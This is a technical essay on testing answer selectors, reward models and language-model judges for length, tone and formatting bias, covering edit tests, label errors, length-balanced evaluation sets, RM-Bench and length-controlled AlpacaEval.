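Within each question, length and score have a correlation of −1, and the selector picks the shortest reply both times. Over all six replies the correlation is 0.85, which wrongly suggests that the selector favours long replies. It is positive only because the refund question has both longer replies and higher scores than the opening-hours question. That difference doesn't affect the selector's choices, because the selector only compares replies to the same question.

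*Ties Matter* (2023), a study of how to evaluate translation metrics, distinguishes three ways to calculate such correlations. Researchers can calculate one correlation across all the translations, or they can group the translations by source passage or by translation system, calculate a correlation within each group, and average the results. Only grouping by passage matches what a selector does. According to *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation* (2024), the researchers who designed the sentinel metrics showed that pooling all the translations or grouping them by system can make comparisons between metrics unfair.

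The way answers are grouped can change a result a lot. *An Empirical Study of Evaluating Long-form Question Answering* (Xian, Fan and colleagues, 2025) compared automatic scores with human ratings of answers from seven language models. One score was BERTScore, which matches the token embeddings of an answer with those of a reference. On ANTIQUE, a set of open-ended questions, its rank correlation with the human ratings was between −0.10 and 0.26 when calculated separately for each model. The paper gives −0.24 for all the models together and labels it an average. An average can't be lower than every value in it, so this figure probably comes from pooling the models' answers.

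One can test a selector for a length effect by calculating the rank correlation between score and length in each pool, then averaging over prompts. The correlation for a single prompt means little, because in a pool of ten, the correlation between unrelated numbers has a standard deviation of about 0.33. Averaging over 400 prompts reduces the standard error to about 0.017.

Where labels exist, a tester can repeat the calculation separately for the correct and the wrong candidates. If the selector is sound, the correlations should fall close to zero, because all candidates in each group have the same label. They persist if the selector is confounded, though some of the remaining correlation may reflect quality, since one correct answer can be more complete than another.

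### Editing one attribute at a time

Correlations can't rule out the effect of an unnoticed attribute that varies with length or tone. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) give an example in their paper on RATE, a method for measuring what reward models respond to. If the negative texts in a dataset also contain more typos, comparing the average scores of positive and negative texts measures the combined effect of sentiment and typos. Changing one attribute of a text while keeping the rest the same avoids this problem.

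A language model can make the changes. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) instructs the model to change one named attribute and then check that the others are unchanged. But models don't fully follow such instructions. For instance, when GPT-4o rewrites a text to change its sentiment, it nearly always corrects typos too.

Reber and colleagues get around this by rewriting twice. To measure the effect of warmth on a warm answer *y*, a model rewrites it coolly, then rewrites the cool version warmly, and the developer compares the two rewrites:

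$$\text{effect} = s(\text{Re}(\text{Re}(y,\text{cool}),\text{warm})) - s(\text{Re}(y,\text{cool}))$$

Here *s* is the selector's score and *Re* is the rewriting step. Both texts have been through the rewriter, so the effect of its typo corrections cancels out. The paper proves that the estimate of the average effect is unbiased if the rewriter's side effects don't depend on the direction of the change and add to the score without interacting with the attribute.

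The second condition holds only approximately for cosine similarity, because rescaling a vector to unit norm makes the influence of each part depend on the others. The first condition is also doubtful for answer length, because a model deletes details when it shortens an answer and has to invent some when it lengthens it again.

It's safer to add padding mechanically, by inserting fixed sentences of thanks or reassurance, than to ask a model for a longer output, which may also add useful content. *One Bias After Another* (2026) used a prompt that made maths solutions two to three times longer, but that prompt also asked for more explanation and context. Because many encoders give openings extra weight, the test needs one version with the padding at the start and another with it at the end.

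| Edit | Sound selector | Confounded selector |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Add padding | Score barely changes | Score consistently rises or consistently falls |
| Remove padding | Score barely changes | Score moves the opposite way |
| Cut needed information | Score falls | Score holds steady or rises |
| Warm or cool the tone | Score barely changes | Score rises as the tone nears the reference's |
| Reverse the verdict | Score falls clearly | Score barely changes |

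A small score change is hard to interpret alone, because its effect on the selection depends on how close the candidates' scores are. The tester should therefore put each edited answer back into the pool in place of the original, run the selector again and record whether its choice changes. Edits to the winner and the runner-up are the most informative. A consensus selector must recalculate the centre of the pool each time, because the edited answer moves it.

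Some choices will change just because the wording changed. A control for this is to have the same model paraphrase candidates without changing their length, tone or verdict. If warming the tone changes 12% of choices and the control paraphrase changes 9%, warmth accounts for about three percentage points.

Any selector that uses a language model should also pass a simpler control, in which it compares a text with itself. In *Semantic Needles in Document Haystacks*, Aksoy, Sabrio and colleagues (2026) tried a scoring method in which a model broke each document into simple statements and code counted the matches. Identical documents scored only 58 out of 100 on average, because the model often broke up the same text differently the second time. An ordinary encoder normally passes this control because it gives the same text the same vector.

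The padding and tone edits test whether a selector is too sensitive, and reversing the verdict tests whether it is not sensitive enough. A selector can fail both tests, for example by reacting to a few added words of thanks but not to a missing "not". Saadany and Orăsan (2021) ran an early version of the reversal test in *BLEU, METEOR, BERTScore*. They compared meaningless translations with readable ones whose only error distorted the sentiment, and concluded that the three metrics needed further tuning to detect such errors.

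### When the labels share the fault

Developers usually validate a selector by checking whether it agrees with quality labels. Agreement is weak evidence if the selector and the labels favour the same lengths.

Suppose there are 100 short answers and 100 long ones, and half of each are correct. An automatic measure labels them, but it marks some incorrect short answers as correct and some correct long answers as incorrect.

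| Answers | Labelled correct | Labelled wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Short and correct | 50 | 0 |
| Short and wrong | 20 | 30 |
| Long and correct | 30 | 20 |
| Long and wrong | 0 | 50 |

The labels are right for 80% of the answers. A scoring rule that only ranks shorter answers higher provides no information about correctness, so its true AUC is 0.50, but its AUC against these labels is 0.70. A rule that identified every correct answer would get only 0.80, because some labels are wrong.

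Random label errors do less harm. In *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) derive how errors unrelated to the score affect the AUC. Their result simplifies to

$$\text{AUC}_{\text{measured}} - 0.5 = (a + b - 1)(\text{AUC}_{\text{true}} - 0.5)$$

where *a* is the share of answers labelled correct that really are correct, and *b* is the share labelled wrong that really are wrong. Errors of this kind pull every method towards 0.5 by the same proportion, so the better method still comes out ahead on average. When the errors depend on something that also moves the score, such as length, some methods gain and others lose, and the ranking can change.

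Santilli and colleagues studied methods that estimate how uncertain a language model is about its answer. Researchers judge these methods by checking whether uncertain answers tend to be wrong, which requires an automatic measure of correctness. They crossed eight uncertainty methods with seven correctness measures, four question-answering datasets and four language models. Four people also labelled each of 450 answers, to show which correctness measures could be trusted. One of the seven correctness measures is the cosine similarity between the sentence embeddings of the answer and a reference, which is the score a reference selector uses.

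The table shows how strongly each measure's results correlated with answer length and how well they agreed with the human labels. Agreement is given as Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The human labelers agreed with one another at a kappa of 0.83 to 0.86.

| Correctness measure | Correlation with length | Agreement with people |
| --- | --- | --- |
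| BERTScore | −0.7 | 0.13–0.16 |
| ROUGE-L F1, threshold 0.3 | −0.6 | 0.20–0.21 |
| Embedding cosine, threshold 0.4 | −0.5 | 0.47–0.50 |
| Embedding cosine, threshold 0.9 | −0.4 | 0.00 |
| ROUGE-L recall | 0.0 | 0.71–0.75 |
| AlignScore | −0.1 | 0.82–0.87 |
| Prompted language-model judge | 0.0 | 0.80–0.85 |

ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that an answer shares with the reference. Its F1 version penalises extra words, while its recall version counts only how much of the reference appears in the answer. AlignScore is a model trained to check whether two texts agree on the facts.

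The measures that agreed best with people had almost no correlation with length, so the longer answers were probably no worse than the short ones. The low scores that BERTScore and embedding cosine gave the longer answers therefore look like bias. To show the consequences, Santilli and colleagues included answer length as an "uncertainty method". It did about as well as real methods when the labels came from word overlap or embeddings, but it came last when they came from AlignScore or the language-model judge.

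These correlations can't replace the within-prompt test, because the experiment used one answer per question. The answers were also single sentences, and all 450 that people labelled came from one small model. But the experiment shows what can go wrong when a developer validates an embedding selector with an embedding-based label.

Xian and colleagues found the same pattern in longer answers. They divided 5,236 answers to questions from three datasets into five groups by length and compared the average scores. ROUGE-L and BERTScore fell as answers got longer. Language-model judges tended to favour longer answers, and their scores on ANTIQUE rose more steeply with length than human ratings did. The paper's introduction says these judges have no significant length bias, but its results and conclusion say they do favour longer answers, and the results are stronger evidence than the introduction.

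Scoring a selector with both a judge that favours long answers and BERTScore, which has the opposite bias, can help test for length effects. A selector that only prefers long answers would score well with the judge and poorly on BERTScore. If a selector beats random choice on both, a simple preference for long or short answers is unlikely to be the reason.

### Length effects in language-model judges

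Language-model judges are now a common source of quality labels, but tests have produced different results on how strongly length affects them. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) summarises earlier research which found that GPT-4 systematically preferred long wrong answers to short correct ones. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, a set of conversations with human preference labels, and measured a length bias below 0.011 for each. The paper warns against generalising from this result because it used one set of judging instructions and one way of measuring differences in length.

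Deliberately lengthened answers give a different result. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five judges 50 pairs of answers. One answer in each pair was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long and supposedly no better. The bias score is the share of pairs where the judge chose the longer answer minus the share where it chose the shorter one.

| Judge | Bias towards the longer answer |
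| --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 |

With 50 pairs, the standard error can be as large as 0.14, so the two negative scores may be due to chance. The paper claims in its summary that all five judges preferred concise answers, but its figures contradict this. All five judges are older models, and newer ones may behave differently.

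Soumik added 25 pairs in which the shorter answer was a cut-off version of the longer one. The judges chose the complete answer in 88% to 100% of these pairs. A judge that always preferred the longer answer would get a perfect score on them, which is a good reason to test padding and missing content together.

Formatting had a larger effect than length. Four of the five judges preferred answers with headings and bullet points to the same content in plain prose. On 30 of these pairs, they chose the formatted version 73% to 97% of the time, while two people chose it 57% of the time. If a selector's candidates differ in formatting, the edit test should include formatting edits.

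Reward models, which developers train to predict human preferences, can also favor either shorter or longer answers. *One Bias After Another* tested whether they could pick a correct solution to a school maths problem over an incorrect one. A Llama-based model from AllenAI succeeded 81.2% of the time when the correct solution was concise and 56.2% when it was wordy. A DeBERTa-based model succeeded 49.5% of the time when the correct solution was concise and 83.7% when it was wordy. If either model were used to score a selector with the same length preference, it could make the selector look more accurate than it is.

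Length can also make judging harder without making a judge prefer long answers. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) compared judges' verdicts with those of experts on outputs averaging about 9,250 tokens. They split each of six datasets into four groups by length and tested four strong judges. Accuracy generally fell with length for research reports in their original document format, scientific surveys and checks of long chains of reasoning. It peaked in the second-shortest group for plain-text research reports, and didn't consistently fall for creative writing or medical reviews. Where judges compared two outputs, the researchers grouped the pairs by average length, so the experiment doesn't show whether judges favour the longer output.

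One case does show a judge overrating a long answer. A user asked how to simulate an electric field around a catalyst when the orientation of the molecules was uncertain. The answer was about 12,000 tokens long, but only a few sentences addressed the orientation problem. Qwen3-Max, one of the strongest judges in the study, gave it 9.26, while the human score was 5.87.

Judges that score similarity can also miss a reversed verdict in a long text. Aksoy and colleagues inserted "not" into one sentence of a document and asked seven language models how similar the result was to the original. For single sentences, the average scores ranged from 18 to 52 out of 100. In documents of 15 to 19 sentences, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99% of the pairs at 90 or higher, while GPT-4o did so for 16%. Such high scores are reasonable as a measure of how much text has changed, but they would be badly misleading as quality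 labels for a reply in which the changed sentence grants or refuses a refund.

### Labels that give an independent check

Answers that a program can verify come closest to an independent label, because the length and friendliness of a response don't affect whether its calculation is right or its code passes the tests. A known answer helps even without a program. When Chen and colleagues gave their judges a reference answer for the long chains of reasoning, average accuracy rose from 54.9% to 81.7%.

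Length can still affect whether a response is marked correct. A program may extract the wrong number from a rambling response, and a response that reaches the output limit before stating its answer counts as wrong. A check that only looks for the right answer somewhere in the text can instead pass a response that lists several possibilities, a problem Santilli and colleagues raise with ROUGE-L recall. The medical questions that all twelve models missed suggest that answer keys contain errors too.

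Most replies to customers can't be checked against a single correct answer, but parts of them can be checked, such as the deadline and return address in a reply about a refund. A checklist of such facts can test whether a selector tends to choose accurate replies, but not whether the replies are clear.

Expert ratings cover more of what makes an answer good. Experts can't completely ignore length and tone if they read the original text, so it helps to give them a plain list of the answer's claims instead. The person or model writing the list can drop a qualification or correct a mistake, and longer answers tend to produce longer lists. Asking experts to rate correctness separately from completeness, as Xian and colleagues did in a similar form, keeps extra detail from raising the correctness rating.

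Clear instructions also help. Santilli and colleagues told their raters to accept extra detail unless it contradicted the reference, but agreement between pairs of raters still ranged from 0.60 to 0.85 on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The cost of expert ratings also limits the size of the test. Chen and colleagues paid about $2,260 for ratings of 640 long research reports, or roughly $3.50 each. At that rate, rating ten candidates for each of 400 prompts would cost about $14,000. A developer could instead collect expert ratings only for prompts where the embedding selector disagrees with a length-only or tone-only selector. These prompts are the most informative, but the selector's accuracy on them won't represent its overall accuracy.

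## Building length-balanced evaluation sets

In a length-balanced evaluation set, the lengths of two answers don't help predict which is better. A selector that always picks the longer answer, or always the shorter, scores 50%. Ordinary data is rarely balanced this way. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites a count of open preference datasets in which the longer response was preferred in 56% to 63% of pairs.

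The 50% figure applies to pairs with one good answer and one bad one. In a larger pool, a length-only selector should pick a good answer as often as a random choice would.

### Why equal average lengths aren't enough

Length can predict which answer is better even when good and bad answers have the same average length. Suppose the better answer is 10 words longer in nine pairs and 90 words shorter in a tenth. The averages are identical, but always picking the longer answer scores 90%.

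Length can also reveal the better answer in a set where that answer is longer in half of the pairs and shorter in the other half. If it is 100 words longer in one half and 10 words shorter in the other, always picking the longer answer scores 50%. But picking the longer answer when the gap exceeds 50 words and the shorter one otherwise scores 100%. No real selector follows that exact rule, but one that gives some weight to length would gain more from the 100-word gaps than it lost from the 10-word gaps.

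A stricter check is to train a small classifier on half of the prompts, with only the lengths of the two candidates as input, and test it on the other half. If the set is balanced, its accuracy should be about 50%. For a selector that compares candidates with a reference, the input should also include the reference's length, because the better answer may usually be the one closer to it in length.

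### Measuring length

Length is usually best measured in tokens, counted with the encoder's own tokenizer, because the encoder processes tokens. A table or a block of code can contain few words but many tokens. If the encoder truncates texts, only the tokens before the cut should count. The length-only test is still worth repeating with word counts, since two answers with the same number of tokens can have different numbers of words.

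Relative differences in length matter more than absolute ones, because ten extra words change a 20-word answer far more than a 500-word one. Answer lengths also tend to be skewed. Chen and colleagues found a median of 115 tokens but a mean of 195 for answers in RewardBench, a widely used test for reward models. With lengths like these, a tolerance of 10% of the longer answer's length works better than a fixed number of tokens.

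### Matching pairs by length

One way to balance a set is to keep only pairs of similar length. For each prompt, the developer pairs every good candidate in the saved pool with every bad one, then drops the pairs whose lengths differ by more than a chosen tolerance. Pairs from prompts with many surviving pairs need a lower weight so that each prompt counts equally.

The main drawback of balancing by length is that it discards data. Suppose the lengths of good and bad answers to a prompt are each normally distributed with a standard deviation of 40 words, and good answers average 20 words longer.

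| Largest difference allowed | Pairs kept | Score for always picking the longer answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No limit | 100% | 64% |
| 24 words | 31% | 54% |
| 12 words | 16% | 52% |
| 6 words | 8% | 51% |

For answers of about 120 words, limiting the length difference within a pair to 12 words, or 10%, removes five-sixths of the pairs. Saved pools still leave enough pairs, because five good and five bad candidates per prompt form 25 pairs, of which about four would remain. A dataset with only one pair per prompt would lose most of its prompts.

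Matching answers by length can't reveal a length bias, because a selector that strongly favours long answers may do well when both answers are equally long but fail when their lengths differ. Matching also tends to remove pairs in which the bad answer is short because it leaves out something essential, so the remaining pairs test for factual errors more than omissions.

### Information mass and AdapAlpaca

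In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) applied length matching to AlpacaEval, a benchmark with 805 instructions. A language-model judge compares each answer from the tested model with a fixed reference answer from GPT-4. The tested model's win rate is the share of comparisons in which the judge prefers its answer.

The paper proposes that a judge sees two components of quality:

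$$Q(z|x) \propto D(z|x) + H(z|x)$$

Here *z* is the answer and *x* is the instruction. *D* is desirability, the probability that the judge accepts the answer. It covers properties such as correctness, consistency and freedom from toxic language, and is defined to be independent of length. *H* is information mass, the amount of information in the answer. Hu and colleagues measure it with conditional entropy, which rises with length.

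In the main experiments, GPT-4 both wrote the answers and judged them. To vary desirability, the researchers told it to write answers that were biased, contradictory, illogical, toxic or rambling, while keeping the entropy close to that of its normal answers. These answers won far fewer than half of their comparisons with normal ones, while answers written to be logical or relevant won more than half. To vary information mass, the researchers asked for more or less detail. Detailed answers won 65.8% of comparisons with normal ones, and concise answers won 16.0%.

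Answers pasted three times in a row were longer but contained no new information, and they won less than half of their comparisons when GPT-4 was the judge. This is the best evidence that GPT-4 wasn't simply rewarding length. Llama 3 8B, a much smaller judge, gave repeated answers a significantly higher win rate, so a weak judge may reward length itself.

The two components are harder to separate in practice than in the formula. Asking for detail can make an answer both more useful and more informative, and entropy doesn't measure whether the reader needs the added facts.

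Hu and colleagues then built AdapAlpaca, which compares each tested answer with a reference of similar length. GPT-4 wrote five reference answers to each instruction, one for each 200-word interval up to 1,000 words. AdapAlpaca compares a 450-word answer, for example, with the reference from the 400–600 interval. The table shows how often each set of new references beat the original AlpacaEval references, which averaged 364 words.

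| Interval | Average length in words | Win rate against the original references |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0–200 | 146 | 20.7% |
| 200–400 | 355 | 47.3% |
| 400–600 | 541 | 62.6% |
| 600–800 | 708 | 71.2% |
| 800–1,000 | 913 | 67.0% |

The same model answered the same questions each time, so changing the requested length alone moved its win rate by about 50 percentage points. The longest answers had the highest entropy but won less often than those of 600 to 800 words. The paper suggests that excessive length can reduce desirability, for example by making an answer less consistent. This weakens its claim that desirability is independent of length.

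Twenty-five people who work with language models also made these comparisons for three kinds of GPT-4 answer: concise, detailed, and both detailed and logical. The judge agreed with them more closely when lengths were similar. Its win rates differed from theirs by an average of about 1 point with the matched references and 4.3 points with the fixed ones. The human raters may also have been influenced by length, since in their comparisons concise answers won 10.8% of the time against the fixed references and 29.6% against the matched ones.

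Wide intervals may explain part of the remaining disadvantage for concise answers, because a 30-word answer falls in the same interval as references averaging 146 words. Fixed intervals can also leave some groups nearly empty, so Chen and colleagues used groups of equal size.

AdapAlpaca can also show how much of a model's improvement depends on length. Hu and colleagues tested TÜLU 2 models before and after direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. DPO made their answers 39% to 45% longer, but most of the improvement in win rate remained after length matching. The largest model gained 8.3 points with fixed references and 7.0 with length-matched ones, and the smallest gained 4.7 and 3.2.

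The same approach would be risky inside an embedding selector. Comparing short candidates with a short reference and long candidates with a long one would score them against different targets. If the encoder places long texts close together, the long candidates could score higher for that reason alone.

### Balancing the direction of the difference

Another method keeps the length differences but makes the better answer longer in half the pairs and shorter in the other half by choosing which pairs to include. Suppose a developer has 1,000 pairs, each from a different prompt, and the better answer is longer in 700 of them. An embedding selector is right on 80% of those 700 pairs and on 40% of the other 300.

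| Pairs | Number | Embedding selector | Always picking the longer answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Better answer longer | 700 | 80% | 100% |
| Better answer shorter | 300 | 40% | 0% |
| Full set | 1,000 | 68% | 70% |
| Balanced set | 600 | 60% | 50% |

On the full set, the selector is right on 560 + 120 = 680 pairs, which is slightly worse than always picking the longer answer. To balance the set, the developer keeps all 300 pairs in which the better answer is shorter and 300 of the others chosen at random. The selector should then be right on about 240 + 120 = 360 of the 600 pairs, or 60%, while always picking the longer answer falls to 50%.

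The standard error for 600 pairs is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{600}} = 0.02$$

or two percentage points. A 95% interval runs from about 56% to 64%, so the selector does better than chance.

The developer can get the same 60% without discarding 400 pairs by averaging the 80% and the 40%. This uses all 1,000 pairs, so the standard error falls to 1.6 points. If several pairs come from the same prompt, these formulas understate the standard error, and repeatedly resampling whole prompts is a safer way to estimate it.

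The balanced score alone doesn't measure length bias, because a selector that was right on 60% of both kinds of pair would get the same score. The 40-point gap between the two rates suggests length bias, though some of it may come from difficulty, since a short correct answer and a long, mostly correct one can be hard to tell apart. Balancing separately for small, medium and large differences in length prevents pairs with large differences from favouring either longer or shorter answers.

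Sentiment also needs to be balanced, because an imbalance in sentiment can look like a length effect. Reber and colleagues demonstrated this with a sentiment classifier, which should respond to sentiment and not to length. They selected film reviews so that the long ones were increasingly likely to be positive. In a simple comparison of long and short reviews, length then appeared to affect the classifier's scores, and the apparent effect grew as the imbalance increased.

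Balancing both length and sentiment requires sorting the pairs into four groups, according to whether the better answer is longer or shorter and warmer or cooler. If 1,000 pairs split into groups of 500, 200, 200 and 100, cutting every group to 100 leaves only 400 pairs. Averaging the four groups' accuracies instead keeps every pair, but the smallest group then contributes the most error.

Consensus selection can't choose between the two candidates in a pair by comparing them only with each other, because their average similarity scores are always equal. The developer should instead calculate each candidate's score within its full pool, then compare the two scores.

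### Crossing content, length and tone

Matching and balancing use answers that already exist, so good and bad answers may still differ in other ways. A crossed design avoids this by creating every combination of the chosen attributes. If the attributes are content (correct or incorrect), length (short or long), and tone (neutral or warm), each prompt has eight answers. Pairing each of the four correct answers with each of the four incorrect ones gives 16 pairs.

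| | Correct answer warmer | Same tone | Correct answer cooler |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct answer longer | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Same length | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Correct answer shorter | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The counts are symmetrical, so a selector that uses only length or only tone gets 50%, with ties counted as half.

For the kettle question, the short neutral answer might give the correct return period of 30 days, and the incorrect version is identical except that it has 60 days instead. The developer then adds the same padding to both to make the long versions, and changes the same phrases in both to make the warm ones. Warmth tends to add words, so if the warm version includes "We're so sorry your new kettle broke", the neutral version needs a plain sentence of about the same length.

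Fixed sentences make the content easier to control but can sound stilted. A language model can write more natural versions, but it may delete the error when shortening an incorrect answer or correct the error when adding detail. Fayyaz and colleagues avoided rewriting by assembling their search documents from existing sentences.

Each rewritten version therefore needs to be checked against a list of the original's claims. The checker should confirm that the version includes every required claim, adds no new errors, and, if it is meant to be incorrect, still contains the intended error. If one version fails and can't be repaired, all eight must be dropped to keep the set balanced. If each version independently has a 95% chance of passing, 66% of prompts remain, and at 90%, 43% remain.

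### Traces left by rewriting

A rewriting model can also make changes that distinguish rewrites from originals, such as the typo corrections described earlier. To test their double-rewriting method, Reber and colleagues added typos only to film reviews that began with a vowel, then asked GPT-4o to rewrite reviews so that they did or didn't begin with one. The first letter should have almost no effect on a reward model, but comparing originals with rewrites made an initial vowel appear to lower the score. The false effect grew with the number of typos, while rewriting twice kept it near zero.

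In a crossed set, every version should therefore go through the rewriter the same number of times. The extra rewriting costs little. Reber and colleagues paid about $60 to rewrite 25,000 film reviews twice with GPT-4o. Human checks are likely to cost much more.

The way the original answers were produced can also leave traces. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) describes a known flaw in RewardBench's maths questions, where the preferred solution often puts the final result in a box and the rejected one puts it after an "Answer" heading. A selector could learn to recognise the box without checking any maths.

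One way to look for such traces is to train a linear probe to tell correct from incorrect answers using only their embeddings, without the question or a reference, and test it on new prompts. If correctness depends on facts that can't be inferred from the answer alone, such as a particular shop's return period, the probe should score about 50%. A much higher score suggests that something in the wording predicts the label.

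### RM-Bench

The best-known benchmark of this kind is described by Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *RM-Bench*. It varies the style of correct and incorrect answers to 1,327 prompts about general knowledge, code, maths and safety. Each prompt has three correct and three incorrect answers: one concise, one detailed in plain text, and one detailed with Markdown, a simple code for formatting such as headings and bullet points. (In the safety questions, "correct" means refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones.)

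A model under test scores all six answers, which gives nine comparisons between a correct and an incorrect one. The correct answer has the more elaborate style in the three Easy comparisons, both answers have the same style in the three Normal ones, and the incorrect answer is more elaborate in the three Hard ones. Always choosing the more elaborate style, and guessing at random when the styles are equal, would score 100% on Easy, 50% on Normal and 0% on Hard, for an average of 50%.

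For the general-knowledge questions, the researchers had GPT-4o write a correct answer, then prompted it to insert factual errors. People checked both answers. The final set keeps 129 of the 519 initial prompts. For maths and code, GPT-4o answered each question several times, and the researchers kept one correct and one incorrect attempt. GPT-4o then removed the Markdown to make the plain version and summarised the plain version to make the concise one.

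An example about Schrödinger's cat shows why the comparison is useful. A reward model gave the correct answer a score of 4.48. Changing "superposition" to "entanglement" made the answer wrong but lowered the score only to 4.47. Adding another clause to the wrong answer raised the score to 4.66.

Answers in the same style can still differ in length. In the published token counts, detailed plain-text answers to general-knowledge questions average 351 tokens when correct and 406 when incorrect. The length difference between styles also varies by subject. The concise version of a correct answer is 89% shorter than the detailed plain-text version for general knowledge, but only 20% shorter for code.

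The counts also suggest that rewriting sometimes removed content. GPT-4o was instructed to remove only the Markdown, but correct safety answers shrank from an average of 385 tokens to 172. Formatting symbols are unlikely to account for a drop that large.

RM-Bench doesn't include concise answers with Markdown, so its Hard score combines the effects of length and formatting. Comparing a concise correct answer with a detailed plain-text incorrect one is a better test of length alone. The benchmark also doesn't vary tone.

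The table shows results for several reward models, as percentages.

| Model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 70.1 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 | 69.5 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 | 64.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B, ordinary training | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 66.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B, reweighted training | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 66.4 |

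Skywork had the highest average in the original 2024 tests but scored below chance on Hard. SOLAR did better on Hard than on Easy, which suggests that it gave plainer answers higher scores.

Newer reward models do much better. *Skill-RM* (2026) lists an average of 92.8% for Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B and 91.5% for its own method, which uses Qwen3.5-27B as a judge. The average weights Easy, Normal and Hard equally, so a model averaging 92.8% must score at least 78.4% on Hard, even with perfect scores on the other two.

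Wang and colleagues produced the Gemma results by estimating how each training pair affected the model's errors on the three kinds of comparison, reweighting the pairs to improve Hard accuracy at the expense of Easy, and retraining the model. Hard accuracy rose by 14.2 points and Easy accuracy fell by 14.0. Normal accuracy fell slightly, so the model relied less on style but didn't become better at judging content. Because they used RM-Bench to guide the reweighting, it is a poor independent test of the result. On RewardBench 2, another benchmark, accuracy fell from 77.4% to 76.0%.

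These results all come from reward models and judges, so they don't show how an embedding selector would perform. To test one that uses a reference, a developer would have to write a reference for each prompt, preferably in both a concise and a detailed version, because the reference's form can determine whether padding helps or hurts, as the earlier filler example showed.

### When the longer answer deserves to win

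A reasonable objection to balancing is that longer answers are often better because they include something the reader needs, such as a deadline or a warning. If the better answer is longer in 70% of real cases, a balanced set gives too much weight to the other 30%, and its score doesn't predict how the selector will perform in use.

Reporting both scores largely resolves this. In the 1,000-pair example, the selector's 68% estimates its accuracy on similar data, and its 60% on the length-balanced set shows how well it does when length gives no help. The length-only scores of 70% and 50% should appear alongside them, because the 68% looks better than it is unless readers know that length alone scores 70%.

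The two underlying rates also help predict what happens if the data changes. If the better answer is longer in a share *p* of pairs, and the rates stay the same, the selector's accuracy is

$$0.80\,p + 0.40\,(1-p)$$

If a new version of the chatbot pads its bad answers so much that *p* falls to 0.3, accuracy drops to 52%.

The same calculation shows when reducing a style bias is worthwhile. For pairs that differ in style, the two Gemma models in the RM-Bench table would be about equally accurate if the better answer had the more elaborate style half of the time. If the better answer were more elaborate 60% of the time, the ordinary model would score 69.5% and the reweighted one 66.8%, so the bias would be useful if the labels were accurate. But people who label answers can also favour length, in which case the 60% would overstate how often the longer answer is really better.

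## Adjusting scores for length and tone by regression

Balanced evaluation sets can reveal a selector's length preference, but they don't change the selector. Regression can correct its scores. A developer models each outcome as the sum of quality, length and tone terms, estimates those terms from many examples, and then computes what the outcome would be if every answer had the same length and tone.

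Leaderboards that rank language models by comparing their answers in pairs already use this method. Nobody seems to have published a test of it on selectors that use embedding similarity, so its value there is inferred from the leaderboards and from general statistics.

### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval's win rates favour models that write long answers. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, estimated what a model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as those of the baseline, the fixed model it competes against. They fitted a logistic regression to the language-model judge's preferences:

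$$P(\text{win}) = \text{logistic}\left(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi \tanh\left(\frac{\text{len}(z_m) - \text{len}(z_b)}{\text{std}(\text{len}(z_m) - \text{len}(z_b))}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\right)$$

The logistic function turns any number into a probability, with zero becoming 50%. *θ_m* and *θ_b* are the general strengths of the tested model and the baseline. The middle term uses the difference in length between their answers, measured in standard deviations, and *φ* sets how strongly that difference affects the judge. The tanh function levels off, so a huge difference has little more effect than a large one. In the last term, *γ_x* is the difficulty of instruction *x*, and the *ψ* values set how much difficulty affects each model.

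The length-controlled win rate is the average predicted chance of winning over all instructions, with the length term set to zero so that only the strength and difficulty terms remain.

Suppose the two models are equally good, difficulty affects them equally, and *φ* is 0.8. If the tested model's answer is longer than the baseline's by one standard deviation of the length difference, the formula gives it a 65% chance of winning. At two standard deviations, the chance is 68%. With the length term at zero, it is 50%.

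Dubois and colleagues tested the correction by asking models for concise, ordinary and detailed answers. GPT-4 Turbo's raw win rate against its own ordinary answers ranged from 22.9% for concise answers to 64.3% for detailed ones. The adjustment narrowed this range to 41.9%–51.6%. The concise answers may still score lower because they leave out useful information, or because the regression removes only part of the length bias.

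The table compares the regression with two simpler corrections. One divides the win rate by a function of the difference in length. The other averages the win rates for longer and shorter answers, like the averaging of pairs described earlier for balanced sets.

| Method | Rank correlation with Chatbot Arena | Variation with requested length | Points gained by cutting off bad answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
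| Raw win rate | 0.94 | 26% | 0.0 |
| Regression | 0.98 | 10% | 8.5 |
| Dividing by a function of length | 0.96 | 15% | 3.6 |
| Averaging longer and shorter answers | 0.95 | 15% | 40.8 |

Chatbot Arena ranks models by people's votes. The rise in correlation with its rankings, from 0.94 to 0.98, is based on 38 models and has a p-value of 0.07, so it may be partly due to chance. Because Arena's voters also favour long answers, close agreement with them doesn't prove the adjusted scores are free of length bias.

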